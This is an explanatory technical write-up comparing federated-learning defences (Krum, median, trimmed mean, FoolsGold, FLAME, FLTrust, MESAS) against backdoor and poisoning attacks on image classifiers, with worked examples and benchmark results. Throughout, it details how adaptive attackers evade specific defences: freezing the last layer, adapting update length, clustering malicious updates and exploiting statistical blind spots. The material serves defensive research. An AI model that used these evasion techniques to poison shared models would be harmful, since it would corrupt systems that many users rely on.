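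Krauß and Dmitrienko tried a method that does not fix the loss weights in advance. It searches for a Pareto-optimal model, one for which no loss can fall without another rising. They used Sener and Koltun's algorithm for multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, but the resulting models had very poor accuracy. Krauß and Dmitrienko believe this happened because the algorithm is designed for networks in which some parameters are shared between tasks and others belong to one task, whereas here every parameter affects every loss.

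They did not test that explanation, and there are others. A model can be Pareto-optimal and still useless to the attacker, for example if it looks perfectly normal but classifies badly. The algorithm is also sensitive to the scale of the losses. At each step it combines the directions that would lower the individual losses, and it gives more weight to losses that respond weakly to changes in the parameters. If the penalties respond much more weakly than the task loss, the task loss will get very little weight.

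The broken models are therefore evidence about only one algorithm in one set-up. Krauß and Dmitrienko could not adapt an attack to all six measures of MESAS, their proposed defence, but they acknowledge that a better method of adapting to many measures may exist.

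## Defences that rely on one or two measures

Most published defences use only one or two measures to assess an update, so an attacker has far fewer penalties to balance than against MESAS. All the defences below take the updates from one round and return a new global model. They differ in what they compute from the updates and in whether they discard, shorten or reweight suspicious ones.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

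Krum selects an update with many close neighbours, on the assumption that honest updates lie near one another. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, after proving that a single malicious client can set any fixed weighted average to any value. ("Byzantine", in distributed computing, describes participants that may behave arbitrarily.) A simple alternative to averaging is to choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding clients can defeat it. One sends an update so extreme that it drags the average far from the honest updates. The other sends an update close to that average, which is then chosen because the average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to all the updates.

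Krum takes the n client updates and f, the maximum number of malicious clients the server expects. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, ignoring more distant updates. The server then uses only the update with the lowest score.

Suppose there are five clients and f = 1, so each score covers two neighbours. The honest updates are A (2, 2), B (3, 2), C (2, 4) and D (0, 2), and the attacker sends E (9, 9).

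| Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 4 | 5 |
| B | 1, 5 | 6 |
| C | 4, 5 | 9 |
| D | 4, 8 | 12 |
| E | 74, 85 | 159 |

Krum selects A, which is close to the honest average of (1.75, 2.5). A plain average of all five would give (3.2, 3.8).

Now suppose D and E are both malicious and send (6, 6) and (6, 6.5). With f = 2, each score covers only the nearest neighbour. A and B score 1, C scores 4, and the two attackers score 0.25 each, so Krum selects an attacker's update. The attackers are far from every honest client, but this doesn't affect their scores because each is the other's nearest neighbour.

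Krum's guarantee does not cover Krauß and Dmitrienko's tests, which had nine attackers among 20 clients. It requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of attackers and n the number of clients, so 20 clients can include at most eight attackers. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes one step of the rule so that it tolerates any minority of attackers, but the protection weakens as the minority grows. For a similar variant, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a robustness bound with a factor of 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)), and a larger factor allows a larger error. With 20 clients, the factor is 6.75 for two attackers and 33 for nine.

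The original guarantee also requires honest updates to agree closely. With 20 clients and f = 8, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires an honest update's typical distance from the true average to be less than about 1/28 of that average's length. Clients with small or varied datasets are unlikely to agree this closely. *Fall of Empires* (2019) describes an attack that exploits their disagreement. All the attackers send the same vector, a small multiple of the honest average with its sign reversed, so the distance between their updates is zero. If the honest updates are scattered widely enough, Krum selects the attackers' vector and the model moves the wrong way.

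Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, so it discards fewer honest updates than Krum. Krauß and Dmitrienko had it keep updates from 30% of the clients, or six out of 20. Eleven clients were honest, so it had to discard at least five honest updates. Its detection accuracy against untargeted attacks was therefore only 75%, even though it kept six honest updates and dropped all nine malicious ones, making 15 correct decisions out of 20.

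### Median and trimmed mean

For both the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value, while the trimmed mean drops a fixed share at each end and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed both and found that the trimmed mean achieves the best possible error rate, up to minor factors. The median works under weaker assumptions, but its error bound has an extra term that shrinks as each client's dataset grows.

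If most clients are honest, the median lies within the range of honest values, but it can still be wrong. *Fall of Empires* gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose average is 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, so the parameter moves the wrong way. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end gives −0.67, and the average of all five is −1.14.

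With nine attackers among 20 clients, the median is the average of the tenth and eleventh values. If the attackers all send very low values, those are the two lowest honest values, so the attackers can push every parameter to the edge of the honest range. The shift in each parameter may be small, but a network has millions of parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that the worst-case error of both methods grows with the square root of the number of parameters, a growth that the best robust methods avoid. ResNet-18 has eleven million parameters, and the square root of that is about 3,300.

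This may explain a surprising result in Krauß and Dmitrienko's tests. When nine clients reversed the sign of every parameter, MA under the median fell to 10%, the same as with no defence. The median of each parameter should still have been an honest client's value, but always one among those closest to zero.

The trimmed mean removes the attackers' values only if it drops enough values at each end. Krauß and Dmitrienko trimmed 5% at each end, which is one value out of 20, so at least seven of the nine malicious values remained for every parameter. Dropping nine at each end would have left two values, whose average is the median. Their results therefore show little about how well a trimmed mean would work with a setting suited to the attack.

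### Clipping and noise

Clipping uses only the length of an update. The server shortens any update that exceeds a limit, without changing its direction, then averages the updates. Some versions also add random noise to the parameters to weaken any remaining backdoor. Clipping counters enlarged updates but does nothing about a backdoor in an update of normal length. In Krauß and Dmitrienko's basic setting, it lowered BA only from 42.94% to 42.81%.

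Adding noise as well lowered MA to 50.78% and raised BA to 60.66%. BA probably rose because the noise damaged the model, not because it strengthened the link between the trigger and the target class. A damaged model that assigns most images to the target class will have a high BA with or without a backdoor. This explanation fits a test on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, where clipping and noise reduced MA from 86.19% to 14.98% and raised BA from 8.01% to 91.72%. Counting how often the noisy model assigns clean images to the target class would show whether the explanation is correct.

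### FoolsGold, FLAME and FLTrust

These three defences compare the directions of updates using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for updates that point the same way and 0 for updates at right angles. It doesn't depend on the updates' lengths, so an attacker can't change it by enlarging an update. For example, (2, 4) is twice as long as (1, 2), but their cosine is 1 because they point the same way.

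FoolsGold treats close similarity between clients' updates as a sign of an attack, which is the opposite of Krum's assumption. Clients controlled by one attacker push the model towards the same goal, so their updates should be more alike than those of honest clients, who have different data. The server computes the cosine similarity between each pair of clients, using only the last layer of their updates, and gives clients that are too similar less weight in the average. The original method also uses updates from earlier rounds.

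FoolsGold can't detect a backdoor in the earlier layers, or attackers whose updates differ from one another. When nine clients added independent noise to their models, FoolsGold produced a global model with an MA of 63.07%, the same as with no defence.

FLAME computes the cosine between whole updates and groups similar ones with a clustering algorithm. It keeps the largest group, which should be honest under the majority assumption. It then shortens the group's longer updates to the median length, averages all the updates in the group and adds noise. The method can fail if the honest updates are too scattered to form one group, because the malicious ones may then form the largest.

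FLAME separated honest from malicious clients perfectly in all three of Krauß and Dmitrienko's untargeted attacks, so those tests isolate the effect of its clipping and noise. After random label flipping, MA was 60.99%, compared with 63.57% for a plain average of the honest updates. The effect was much larger in a longer run that started from an untrained model, where the noise halted training in round five.

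FLTrust weights each client's update by its cosine similarity to an update the server trains on its own clean data (100 images in Krauß and Dmitrienko's tests). It also takes the update's length into account. A malicious update can still receive more weight than an honest one. If the server's update is (1, 0), an honest update of (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6, while a malicious update of (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.8. A backdoor confined to one layer may also have little effect on a cosine computed over the whole update. In the longer test run, FLTrust gave every client a weight of zero after round 45, so the model stopped learning.

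### Results on IID data

Krauß and Dmitrienko tested these defences for one round on CIFAR-10, with nine malicious clients out of 20. They adapted public code where it existed and reimplemented the other methods. Each cell below gives BA, then MA, in percent. The second column shows the basic setting with the pixel backdoor. In the third, the attacker raised the PDR to 0.3 and froze the last layer at honestly trained values. In the fourth, the attacker kept the PDR at 0.1 and added a penalty to its training loss to make the length of its updates look normal.

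| Defence | Basic setting | Last layer frozen | Length adapted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.94 / 63.81 | 63.54 / 63.27 | 83.74 / 49.18 |
| Krum | 83.53 / 59.75 | 93.14 / 56.18 | 89.90 / 52.00 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.05 / 64.18 | 93.83 / 62.01 | 95.80 / 41.86 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.13 / 63.51 | 65.35 / 62.86 | 85.75 / 51.07 |
| Median | 44.60 / 51.22 | 60.30 / 49.61 | 74.76 / 39.76 |
| Clipping | 42.81 / 63.80 | 63.52 / 63.26 | 83.74 / 49.19 |
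| Clipping and noise | 60.66 / 50.78 | 75.67 / 59.32 | 90.37 / 41.47 |
| FoolsGold | 1.85 / 63.57 | 63.54 / 63.27 | 1.85 / 63.57 |
| FLAME | 79.17 / 60.96 | 88.80 / 62.21 | 84.53 / 44.56 |
| FLTrust | 23.08 / 63.49 | 45.54 / 63.17 | 74.71 / 55.15 |

Averaging only the honest updates gave a BA of 1.85% and an MA of 63.57%. FoolsGold matched both figures in the basic setting, so it apparently removed the malicious clients and kept the honest ones. FLTrust roughly halved BA and barely lowered MA. The median raised BA slightly compared with no defence and lowered MA by about 12 points.

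Krum, Multi-Krum and FLAME nearly doubled BA because they kept malicious models and dropped honest ones. With no defence, the eleven honest updates dilute the backdoor. Averaging only the nine malicious models gives a BA of 83.00%, almost exactly Multi-Krum's result, which suggests that all six models Multi-Krum kept were malicious. Krum's BA of 83.53% is close to the 85.13% average for malicious local models and far from the 4.56% average for honest ones.

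FLAME relies on the same kind of comparison as the simple clustering defence that accepted all nine malicious models and only two honest ones. This raised the malicious models' share of the average from 45% to 82%. The malicious models presumably looked alike because they had all learned the same trigger and target class, while the honest ones differed in many small ways.

Krum's failure in the basic setting was partly bad luck. Krauß and Dmitrienko say that slight changes to some of the models could have led it to choose an honest one. When the attacker rescaled its updates to the average honest length, Krum did choose an honest model, and BA was only 3.98%, compared with 51.15% without a defence. Because Krum keeps a single model, its BA in any one round will be close to either the malicious or the honest figure, so one round is weak evidence of how often it fails. Multi-Krum's BA against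 the rescaled attack was 56.23%, still higher than with no defence.

The type of backdoor matters too. The table below shows BA for three others, again without any adaptation to the defence:

| Defence | Clean-label, PDR 0.5 (%) | Edge-case, PDR 0.3 (%) | Label flip (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.92 | 6.63 | 49.20 |
| Krum | 75.65 | 20.91 | 1.30 |
| Multi-Krum | 82.38 | 18.87 | 0.40 |
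| Median | 25.66 | 2.55 | 5.60 |
| FoolsGold | 1.85 | 2.55 | 0.20 |
| FLAME | 77.12 | 18.87 | 2.40 |
| FLTrust | 37.83 | 5.10 | 0.20 |

Krum, Multi-Krum and FLAME strengthened the clean-label and edge-case backdoors but nearly eliminated the label flip, which causes large changes in the last layer. Testing only with label flipping would have made all three defences look excellent. FoolsGold kept BA at or below 2.55% for all six types of backdoor in the study.

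The ranking changes again for sign flipping. Krum, Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and FLAME excluded the malicious models, but MA stayed at 10% under clipping, the trimmed mean and the median, and reached only 26.97% under FLTrust.

### What adaptation changes

Freezing the last layer defeated FoolsGold. BA (63.54%) and MA (63.27%) were identical to the values with no defence, which suggests that FoolsGold gave every client the same weight. At a PDR of 0.1, BA was also the same with and without FoolsGold, at 42.22%.

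Adapting the length of the update did not help against FoolsGold. BA stayed at 1.85% because the last layers of the malicious updates still resembled one another. An attacker therefore has to adapt to the measure that the defence checks. An attacker that doesn't know which defence the server uses could both freeze the last layer and adapt the length, although each restriction may make the backdoor harder to train.

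Against Krum and Multi-Krum, the attacker used the penalty to bring its models to similar distances from the global model, close to those of honest models. This gave the malicious models similar Krum scores, and BA rose to 89.90% with Krum and 95.80% with Multi-Krum. The attack reached 83.74% with no defence, so BA was about 6 and 12 points higher with these defences. With FLTrust, BA was 74.71%, about 9 points lower than with no defence.

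A server with even a small test set could notice the drop in MA that the length-adapted attack causes and reject the round. FLTrust already requires such a set, so combining its weights with a simple accuracy check might have stopped this attack. The attack on FoolsGold would have passed the check because MA was slightly higher after the round than before.

The attacker needed no special adaptation to defeat FLAME. Raising the PDR to 0.3 increased the BA under FLAME to 88.44%, and rescaling the updates as well increased it to 91.34%.

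### Independent benchmarks

Krauß and Dmitrienko compared these methods with their own defence in tests where nearly half the clients were malicious. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested many of the same defences in *BackFed*, also using CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, but with non-IID data and ten malicious clients out of 100. The server picked ten clients at random each round, so a typical round had about one attacker. The attackers did not know which defence was in use.

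In the repeated attack, the malicious clients planted a pixel pattern over 300 rounds whenever the server selected them. In the single-round attack, they all took part in the same round and enlarged their updates. The results are averages over 30 rounds:

| Defence | BA, repeated attack (%) | BA, single-round attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.2 | 99.4 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 75.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | not given |
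| Median | 59.5 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 0.8 |
| Clipping | 48.9 | 0.0 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 100.0 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | not given |

Krum was the best of these defences against the repeated attack and FoolsGold the worst, the reverse of their positions in the single-round attack. The number of attackers per round probably explains much of this. A lone attacker, as in the first Krum example above, has no other malicious update close to its own, so Krum usually gives it a poor score. FoolsGold then has no group of similar malicious updates to detect, and may instead penalise honest clients whose updates happen to be similar. In the single-round attack, the malicious updates were far from the honest ones but close together, so Krum failed as in the second example.

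FLAME did worse than no defence here too. In rounds with at least one attacker, only 4.1% of the updates it discarded were malicious. At least 10% of all updates in those rounds were malicious, so discarding updates at random would have done better. Multi-Krum's result overstates how well it would do in practice, because Dao and colleagues gave it the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know.

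IBA, an attack that optimises its trigger against the current model, reached a BA of 100% under every defence in the table. The optimised trigger already made the model classify up to 60% of test images as the target class before the attacker had poisoned any updates. The attack therefore partly exploits a weakness in the unpoisoned model, which inspecting updates cannot remove.

Other comparisons also find that results for the same defence vary widely. *FedBAP* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports backdoor success rates on IID data of 0.63% to 89.96% under Krum, 0.53% to 90.12% under FLAME and 7.82% to 100% under FLTrust. For untargeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues conclude that Krum, Multi-Krum and the median cope well with random noise and reversed updates. These defences have much more difficulty detecting attacks that imitate the statistics of honest updates.

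*When Does Trust Help?* (2026) tested defences that weight clients by trust, as FLTrust does, on systems that detect network intrusions. On one dataset, these defences cut a backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to between 40% and 59%, but on another, the same trigger defeated every method tested.

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how the attacks and defences were coded. Dao and colleagues found errors in several published attacks, including one whose faulty distance calculation weakened the defence it was tested against. *When Does Trust Help?* could not successfully transfer one published defence to its own setting, and concludes that results in its field are hard to reproduce when researchers don't release their code. Krauß and Dmitrienko's reimplementations could contain similar mistakes, but Krum's weakness against clustered attackers and FoolsGold's failure to examine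 the earlier layers follow from the rules themselves.

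## MESAS: six measures and repeated statistical filtering

An attacker can defeat FoolsGold by freezing the last layer, the only layer it examines. Krauß and Dmitrienko designed MESAS (the name comes from "Metric-Cascades") to close such gaps. The server computes six measures for each local model, both for each layer and for the whole network. It compares the clients' values, discards models that stand out on any measure, and averages the rest with FedAvg. Unlike FLAME, MESAS adds no noise to the result, and unlike FLTrust, it needs no clean data at the server.

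### The six measures

Let L<sub>j</sub> and G<sub>j</sub> be the values of parameter j in the local and global models, and P the number of parameters. For a single layer, the same formulas apply to that layer's parameters alone.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{COS} &= 1 - \frac{\sum_j L_j G_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j L_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j G_j^2}} \\
\text{EUCL} &= \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (L_j - G_j)^2} \\
\text{COUNT} &= \text{number of } j \text{ with } L_j > G_j \\
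\text{VAR} &= \frac{1}{P}\sum_j (L_j - \bar{L})^2 \\
\text{MIN} &= \min_{j:\,L_j \neq G_j} \lvert L_j - G_j \rvert \\
\text{MAX} &= \max_j \lvert L_j - G_j \rvert
\end{aligned}
$$

COS is the cosine distance between the local and the global model, which is 0 when they point the same way. Krauß and Dmitrienko print its formula with only one argument, but their text describes the distance between the two models, as written here. EUCL is the length of the update. COUNT is the number of parameters that increased, and VAR is the variance of the local model's parameters. MIN is the smallest non-zero change in a parameter, and MAX is the largest change.

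In her talk *Confronting Adaptive Attackers in Federated Learning*, Dmitrienko explains most of these measures by what the others would miss. COS and EUCL are the usual starting point, but two quite different models can lie at the same angle and distance from the global model. For example, if the global model is (2, 0), the local models (1.9, 0.3) and (1.9, −0.3) have the same values on both measures. COUNT separates them because one parameter increased in the first model and none in the second.

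An attacker might match all three measures and hide the backdoor in an unusual spread of values, so MESAS also checks VAR. But a few extreme parameters barely change a variance computed over millions. In a network of eleven million parameters, moving one parameter by 0.1 from the mean adds only about one billionth to the variance. MAX detects such a change directly.

The example model has four parameters. The global model is (1.0, −0.5, 0.2, 0.8), a benign client's update is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), and a malicious client's is (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.197). Adding each update to the global model gives the local models, which are (1.1, −0.6, 0.3, 0.7) for the benign client and (1.02, −0.48, 0.22, 0.997) for the malicious one.

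| Measure | Benign | Malicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COS | 0.0084 | 0.0054 |
| EUCL | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| COUNT | 2 | 4 |
| VAR | 0.397 | 0.385 |
| MIN | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| MAX | 0.1 | 0.197 |

Checking only length would show no difference between the models, and checking for large angles would favour the malicious one. The other measures differ, but the server needs models from more than one honest client to tell whether a difference is unusual.

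Computing the measures layer by layer can reveal differences between updates that have the same overall length. Suppose the first two parameters form one layer and the last two another. The benign update has a length of 0.141 in each layer, while the malicious update has a length of 0.028 in the first and 0.198 in the second, so EUCL separates the two clients. Layer-by-layer checks also limit what the attacker gains by freezing a layer.

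The number of checks grows with the number of layers. PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, stores the trainable parameters of ResNet-18 in 62 arrays. If each array counts as a layer, applying the six measures to every layer and to the whole model gives 378 values per client. Honest clients as well as attackers have to look normal on all of them, which is why the significance level of the tests matters.

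### What the measures respond to

The six measures overlap. A local model usually lies very close to the global one, and when an update is short compared with the model, COS is approximately

$$\text{COS} \approx \frac{\lVert U_\perp \rVert^2}{2\,\lVert G \rVert^2}$$

where U<sub>⊥</sub> is the part of the update at right angles to the global model. If most of the update lies at right angles to it, COS is nearly a function of EUCL, and an attacker who matches one has almost matched the other.

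Rescaling affects the measures differently. If an attacker halves an update, EUCL, MIN and MAX also halve, COS falls to about a quarter of its value, and COUNT stays the same. In the example, halving the malicious update would bring MAX down to 0.0985, close to the benign value, but COUNT would still be 4 and the update would now be too short.

COUNT can also be very sensitive. If each of eleven million parameters had an independent 50% chance of rising, COUNT would average 5.5 million with a standard deviation of only about 1,700. An attack that made an extra 0.1% of the parameters rise would increase COUNT by 11,000, more than six standard deviations. Real parameters do not move independently, so COUNT varies more than this among honest clients, but a small systematic shift may still be detectable.

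VAR is less straightforward. Dmitrienko motivates it with an attacker who increases the variance of the updates, but the formula uses the parameters of the local model. The two are related by

$$\text{Var}(L) = \text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(U) + 2\,\text{Cov}(G,U)$$

The covariance term is positive when parameters above the average tend to rise and those below it tend to fall. For the benign client in the example, the three terms are 0.3419, 0.0100 and 0.0450. For the malicious client, they are 0.3419, 0.0059 and 0.0376. The covariance contributes more than the variance of the update for both clients, and the imbalance can be much greater in a large network. If changes are typically 1% as large as the parameters' spread, the variance of the update adds only 0.01% to VAR, while a correlation of 0.1 between parameters and their changes adds 0.2%. VAR therefore mainly detects updates that strengthen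 or weaken the model's existing pattern of large and small values.

MIN probably contributes least. If the sizes of eleven million changes were spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, the smallest would average about one billionth, and chance would make it vary between clients by about as much as that average. An attacker who doubled its update would double the expected MIN, but honest clients' values would often differ by more than a factor of two. An update enlarged twentyfold would be easier to detect, but EUCL and MAX would also reveal it.

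Simple attacks can leave one measure unchanged while changing the others greatly. If the benign client in the example reversed the sign of all its parameters, VAR would stay at 0.397, but COS would rise from 0.0084 to 1.99 and EUCL from 0.2 to 2.85.

### The filtering loop

Once the server has the measures, it looks for groups of unusual models and removes them in repeated passes.

1. For a given measure, it takes the values of all the clients still under consideration and splits them at the median.
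2. It compares the two sides with three statistical tests: a t-test, Levene's test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
3. It also applies the three-sigma rule, which flags a value more than three standard deviations from the mean.
4. If a test is significant, it divides the models into two clusters and drops the smaller one.
5. It repeats the process with the remaining models until no test is significant.

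The reasoning assumes that most models are benign, which keeps the median within the range of benign values. Without an attack, the values should be spread similarly on both sides of the median. A group of malicious models with unusually high values makes the spread above the median differ from the spread below it.

A t-test compares averages, so it has to be applied to distances from the median, not raw values. Otherwise every round would look suspicious. Suppose there are eleven honest values, the whole numbers from 95 to 105. The five values below the median average 97 and the five above it average 103, which gives a highly significant t statistic of 6 even though all the values are honest. The distances from the median are 1 to 5 on both sides, so their t statistic is 0.

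If nine malicious clients with values of 116 to 124 are added, the median of all twenty values is 104.5. The ten values below the median are 5 units from it on average, and the ten above are 14 units from it. The t statistic is 4.6, which is significant at any usual level. Clustering splits the values into a group of eleven and a group of nine, and the server drops the nine. The remaining values are symmetrical around their median, so the loop stops, and all eleven honest clients remain.

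The tests detect different irregularities. Levene's test compares how much the values vary on each side, so it can distinguish distances of 4, 5 and 6 from distances of 1, 5 and 9, which have the same average. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the full distributions. At each distance from the median, it compares the share of values on each side that lie within that distance, then takes the largest gap. In the example with nine malicious clients, all the values on the lower side lie within 9.5 units of the median, but only one in ten on the upper side does, so the gap is 90 percentage points.

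Repeating the filtering helps when several attacks happen at once. Suppose eleven honest clients have values near 100, five malicious clients have values near 120, and four malicious clients with a different backdoor have values near 150. The first division may separate only the four most extreme models from the other sixteen. After the server removes those four, a second pass can find the five near 120.

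Repetition also lets mistakes accumulate. Dropping the smaller cluster is safe only while most of the remaining models are benign. With eleven benign and nine malicious models, an early pass that wrongly removed three benign ones would leave eight benign and nine malicious. A later pass that separated the two groups correctly would then discard the benign models because they formed the smaller cluster.

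Splitting at the median creates a different weakness. Suppose twelve honest clients have values spread evenly between 95 and 105, while four malicious clients are at 80 and four are at 120. The values on each side of the median are equally spread out, so none of the three tests finds a difference, and the malicious values are only about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. Coordinated attackers could arrange this for a measure they control directly, such as length, although the shorter updates would have less influence. They would still have to look normal on the other measures.

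### Where the three-sigma rule stops working

The three-sigma rule finds isolated outliers, which the comparison of the two sides detects poorly. Suppose 19 honest clients have values from 91 to 109, and a lone attacker has a value of 160. The t statistic is only 0.9, because the extreme value raises both the average and the variation on its side. Even as the attacker's value grows, the statistic only approaches 1. The largest gap in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is just 10 percentage points. The three-sigma rule detects the attacker because its value is 3.9 standard deviations from the mean.

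However, the outlier also raises the standard deviation used to judge it. This limits how many standard deviations from the mean any value can be. Let one of n values lie a distance d from the mean of all n. Deviations from the mean sum to zero, so the other n − 1 deviations must add up to −d. Their squares are smallest in total when the deviations are all equal, which gives a total of at least d²/(n − 1). The sample variance s² therefore satisfies

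$$s^2 \geq \frac{1}{n-1}\left(d^2 + \frac{d^2}{n-1}\right) = \frac{n\,d^2}{(n-1)^2}$$

and rearranging gives

$$\frac{d}{s} \leq \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

| Values compared | Greatest possible distance, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 4.25 |
| 15 | 3.61 |
| 11 | 3.02 |
| 10 | 2.85 |

With ten models or fewer, the three-sigma rule cannot flag any value, however extreme. This holds even if the variance is computed by dividing by n instead of n − 1, because a value can then lie at most √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, which is exactly 3 for ten values. With eleven values, the rule flags one only if the other ten are almost identical. In the basic setting, eleven models remain after the filter removes all nine malicious ones, so the rule is practically useless from then on.

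The rule can fail earlier if outliers resemble each other. In a round of twenty clients, two malicious clients with the same value can be at most 2.92 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule misses both. In the example with values of 116 to 124, which had nine malicious clients, the most extreme value was only 1.4 standard deviations from the mean, and detection depended on comparing the two sides.

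Small rounds with a single attacker are therefore a difficult case. In the ten-client rounds of Dao and colleagues' benchmark, the three-sigma rule could not work even in the first pass. The t-test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the common form of Levene's test, which measures deviations from each side's median, all respond weakly to a single outlier. A lone attacker might pass with a value that anyone reading the list would question. Krauß and Dmitrienko's basic setting, with nine malicious clients out of twenty, does not cover this case.

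The choice of tests matters. Dmitrienko's talk lists a t-test, an F-test and the three-sigma rule, while the paper has Levene's test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test alongside the t-test. An F-test divides one side's variance by the other's. For the lone attacker with a value of 160, that ratio is about 34, which is highly significant, so an F-test would detect the attacker without the three-sigma rule. In a round of ten, with nine honest values from 96 to 104 and the attacker at 160, the ratio would be 265.

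But an F-test is much more likely than Levene's test to raise a false alarm when honest values do not follow a normal distribution. One honest client with unusual data could trigger it. Levene's test is less sensitive to such clients and, for the same reason, to a lone attacker. The two descriptions of MESAS can therefore lead to different decisions about the same models.

### Results on IID data

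Krauß and Dmitrienko tested MESAS in the same one-round experiments as the single-measure defences. The table shows the global model's BA for the pixel backdoor in the basic setting, for the same backdoor with more poisoned data, and for a test that replaces ResNet-18 with SqueezeNet, a small image-recognition network.

| Test | No defence (%) | MESAS (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic setting, PDR 0.1 | 42.94 | 1.85 |
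| PDR 0.3 | 61.96 | 1.95 |
| SqueezeNet | 10.32 | 10.80 |

In the basic setting, MESAS did as well as a perfect filter, but so did FoolsGold, so this test does not show that MESAS is better than a much simpler defence. At a PDR of 0.3, BA was 0.1 points higher, which could easily come from dropping an honest client and is not evidence of a surviving backdoor.

The comparison with Krum, Multi-Krum and FLAME is more informative, since all three failed in the basic setting when the malicious models resembled one another. MESAS also groups similar models, but it does so using measures on which malicious and honest models differ, and keeps the larger of two groups. The close similarity of the malicious models then helps MESAS remove them, provided that the honest clients are in the majority.

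With SqueezeNet, BA was slightly higher with MESAS than without a defence. Random guessing among ten classes would give a BA of 10%, so the backdoor had barely any effect in either case. The result is therefore only weak evidence against MESAS, and no evidence for it.

MESAS detected the three untargeted attacks with accuracies of 95% (random labels), 100% (reversed signs) and 100% (added noise). With twenty clients, 95% means one wrong decision. Multi-Krum was less accurate, at 75%, while FLAME made no mistakes. The advantage of MESAS over FLAME is that it leaves the accepted updates unchanged.

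MESAS did less well against the clean-label backdoor, for which Krauß and Dmitrienko report false negatives. They mostly use this term for honest models that a defence discards. If they use it that way here, the errors deprived the global model of some useful training but did not let the backdoor through. Discarding a few honest clients does little harm when all the clients have similar data, but it matters more when the discarded clients hold data that nobody else has. Krauß and Dmitrienko tested non-IID data separately.

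These experiments test whether MESAS detects attackers who have not adapted to all of its measures. Several older defences can also do this for at least some attacks. The case for using six measures depends more on how well MESAS works against an attacker who knows all six.

### The authors' attack on MESAS

Krauß and Dmitrienko tried to evade their own defence with the strong adaptive adversary and its scaled penalties. The results varied by measure:

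- The attack could match benign values of COS, EUCL, MIN and MAX.
- It could match VAR at times, but with a large loss of MA.
- It never matched COUNT.

The four measures the attack could match are all closely tied to the size of the changes. Training can gradually reduce an update's length, the attacker can rescale the finished update, and COS largely follows EUCL.

VAR presents a different problem. The direction in which a parameter must move to change the variance depends on whether it is above or below the mean, and the penalty pushes hardest on the parameters farthest from the mean:

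$$\frac{\partial\,\text{VAR}}{\partial L_j} = \frac{2\,(L_j - \bar{L})}{P}$$

The largest parameters are often important for ordinary classification, so a strong penalty on VAR may damage the main task. This would fit the observed loss of MA, though other explanations are possible. Each of the eleven million parameters also has only a tiny effect on the variance, so the attacker needs a large λ for the penalty to influence training.

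The loss of MA is a drawback for a backdoor attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, but it does not help MESAS detect the attack. The six measures do not include accuracy, and a server without test data can't detect that the model has become worse. An attacker who doesn't mind damaging the model could accept the loss, and would then do untargeted harm as well as plant a backdoor. In practice, the claim that MESAS resists adaptive attackers therefore relies heavily on COUNT.

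COUNT is hard to control with a penalty because training adjusts parameters by following the slope of the loss, and COUNT changes only when a parameter crosses its value in the global model. In the worked example, the first malicious change is 0.02. Reducing it to 0.019 or 0.001 leaves COUNT at 4, and only a negative change would lower it to 3. The slope of COUNT is therefore zero almost everywhere, and so is the slope of a penalty computed directly from it. Increasing λ does not help, because it only multiplies this zero slope.

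An attacker could replace the exact count with a smooth approximation that changes gradually as a parameter nears its global value, which gives training a slope to follow. An approximation that is too gradual may differ noticeably from the count the server computes, while one that is too steep again has almost no slope for most parameters. An attack can therefore fail on COUNT because of the approximation it uses, even if a model with a normal COUNT and a working backdoor exists.

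The measures also affect one another, which Dmitrienko gives as a reason why matching them all is difficult. In the worked example, to lower MAX from 0.197 to the benign value of 0.1 without shortening the update, the attacker must enlarge the other changes from 0.02 to about 0.1. This also corrects MIN, but the backdoor may have depended on the one large change. COUNT stays at 4 unless some of the enlarged changes are negative, and reversing them could interfere with the backdoor again. The example can't show how severe this conflict is in practice, because a network with millions of parameters leaves far more room to compensate than the four used here.

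Dmitrienko describes the resistance of MESAS to adaptive attackers as "demonstrated empirically". She contrasts it with CrowdGuard, a defence she also developed with colleagues and calls resilient by design. In CrowdGuard, the server sends the local models to the clients, and each client runs them on its own data and compares their layer outputs with the global model's. The clients report which models look suspicious, and the server combines the reports. An attacker can adjust its model's parameters to match measures it knows, but it can't check how the model will behave on the honest clients' data because it doesn't have that data.

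One drawback of CrowdGuard is that it needs special hardware on the clients. Clients receive one another's models, which could expose information about the training data, so the analysis has to run inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that the device's owner cannot inspect. MESAS runs entirely on the server and needs no such hardware on the clients. That makes it easier to deploy, but also lets the attacker compute every measure on its own model before sending it.

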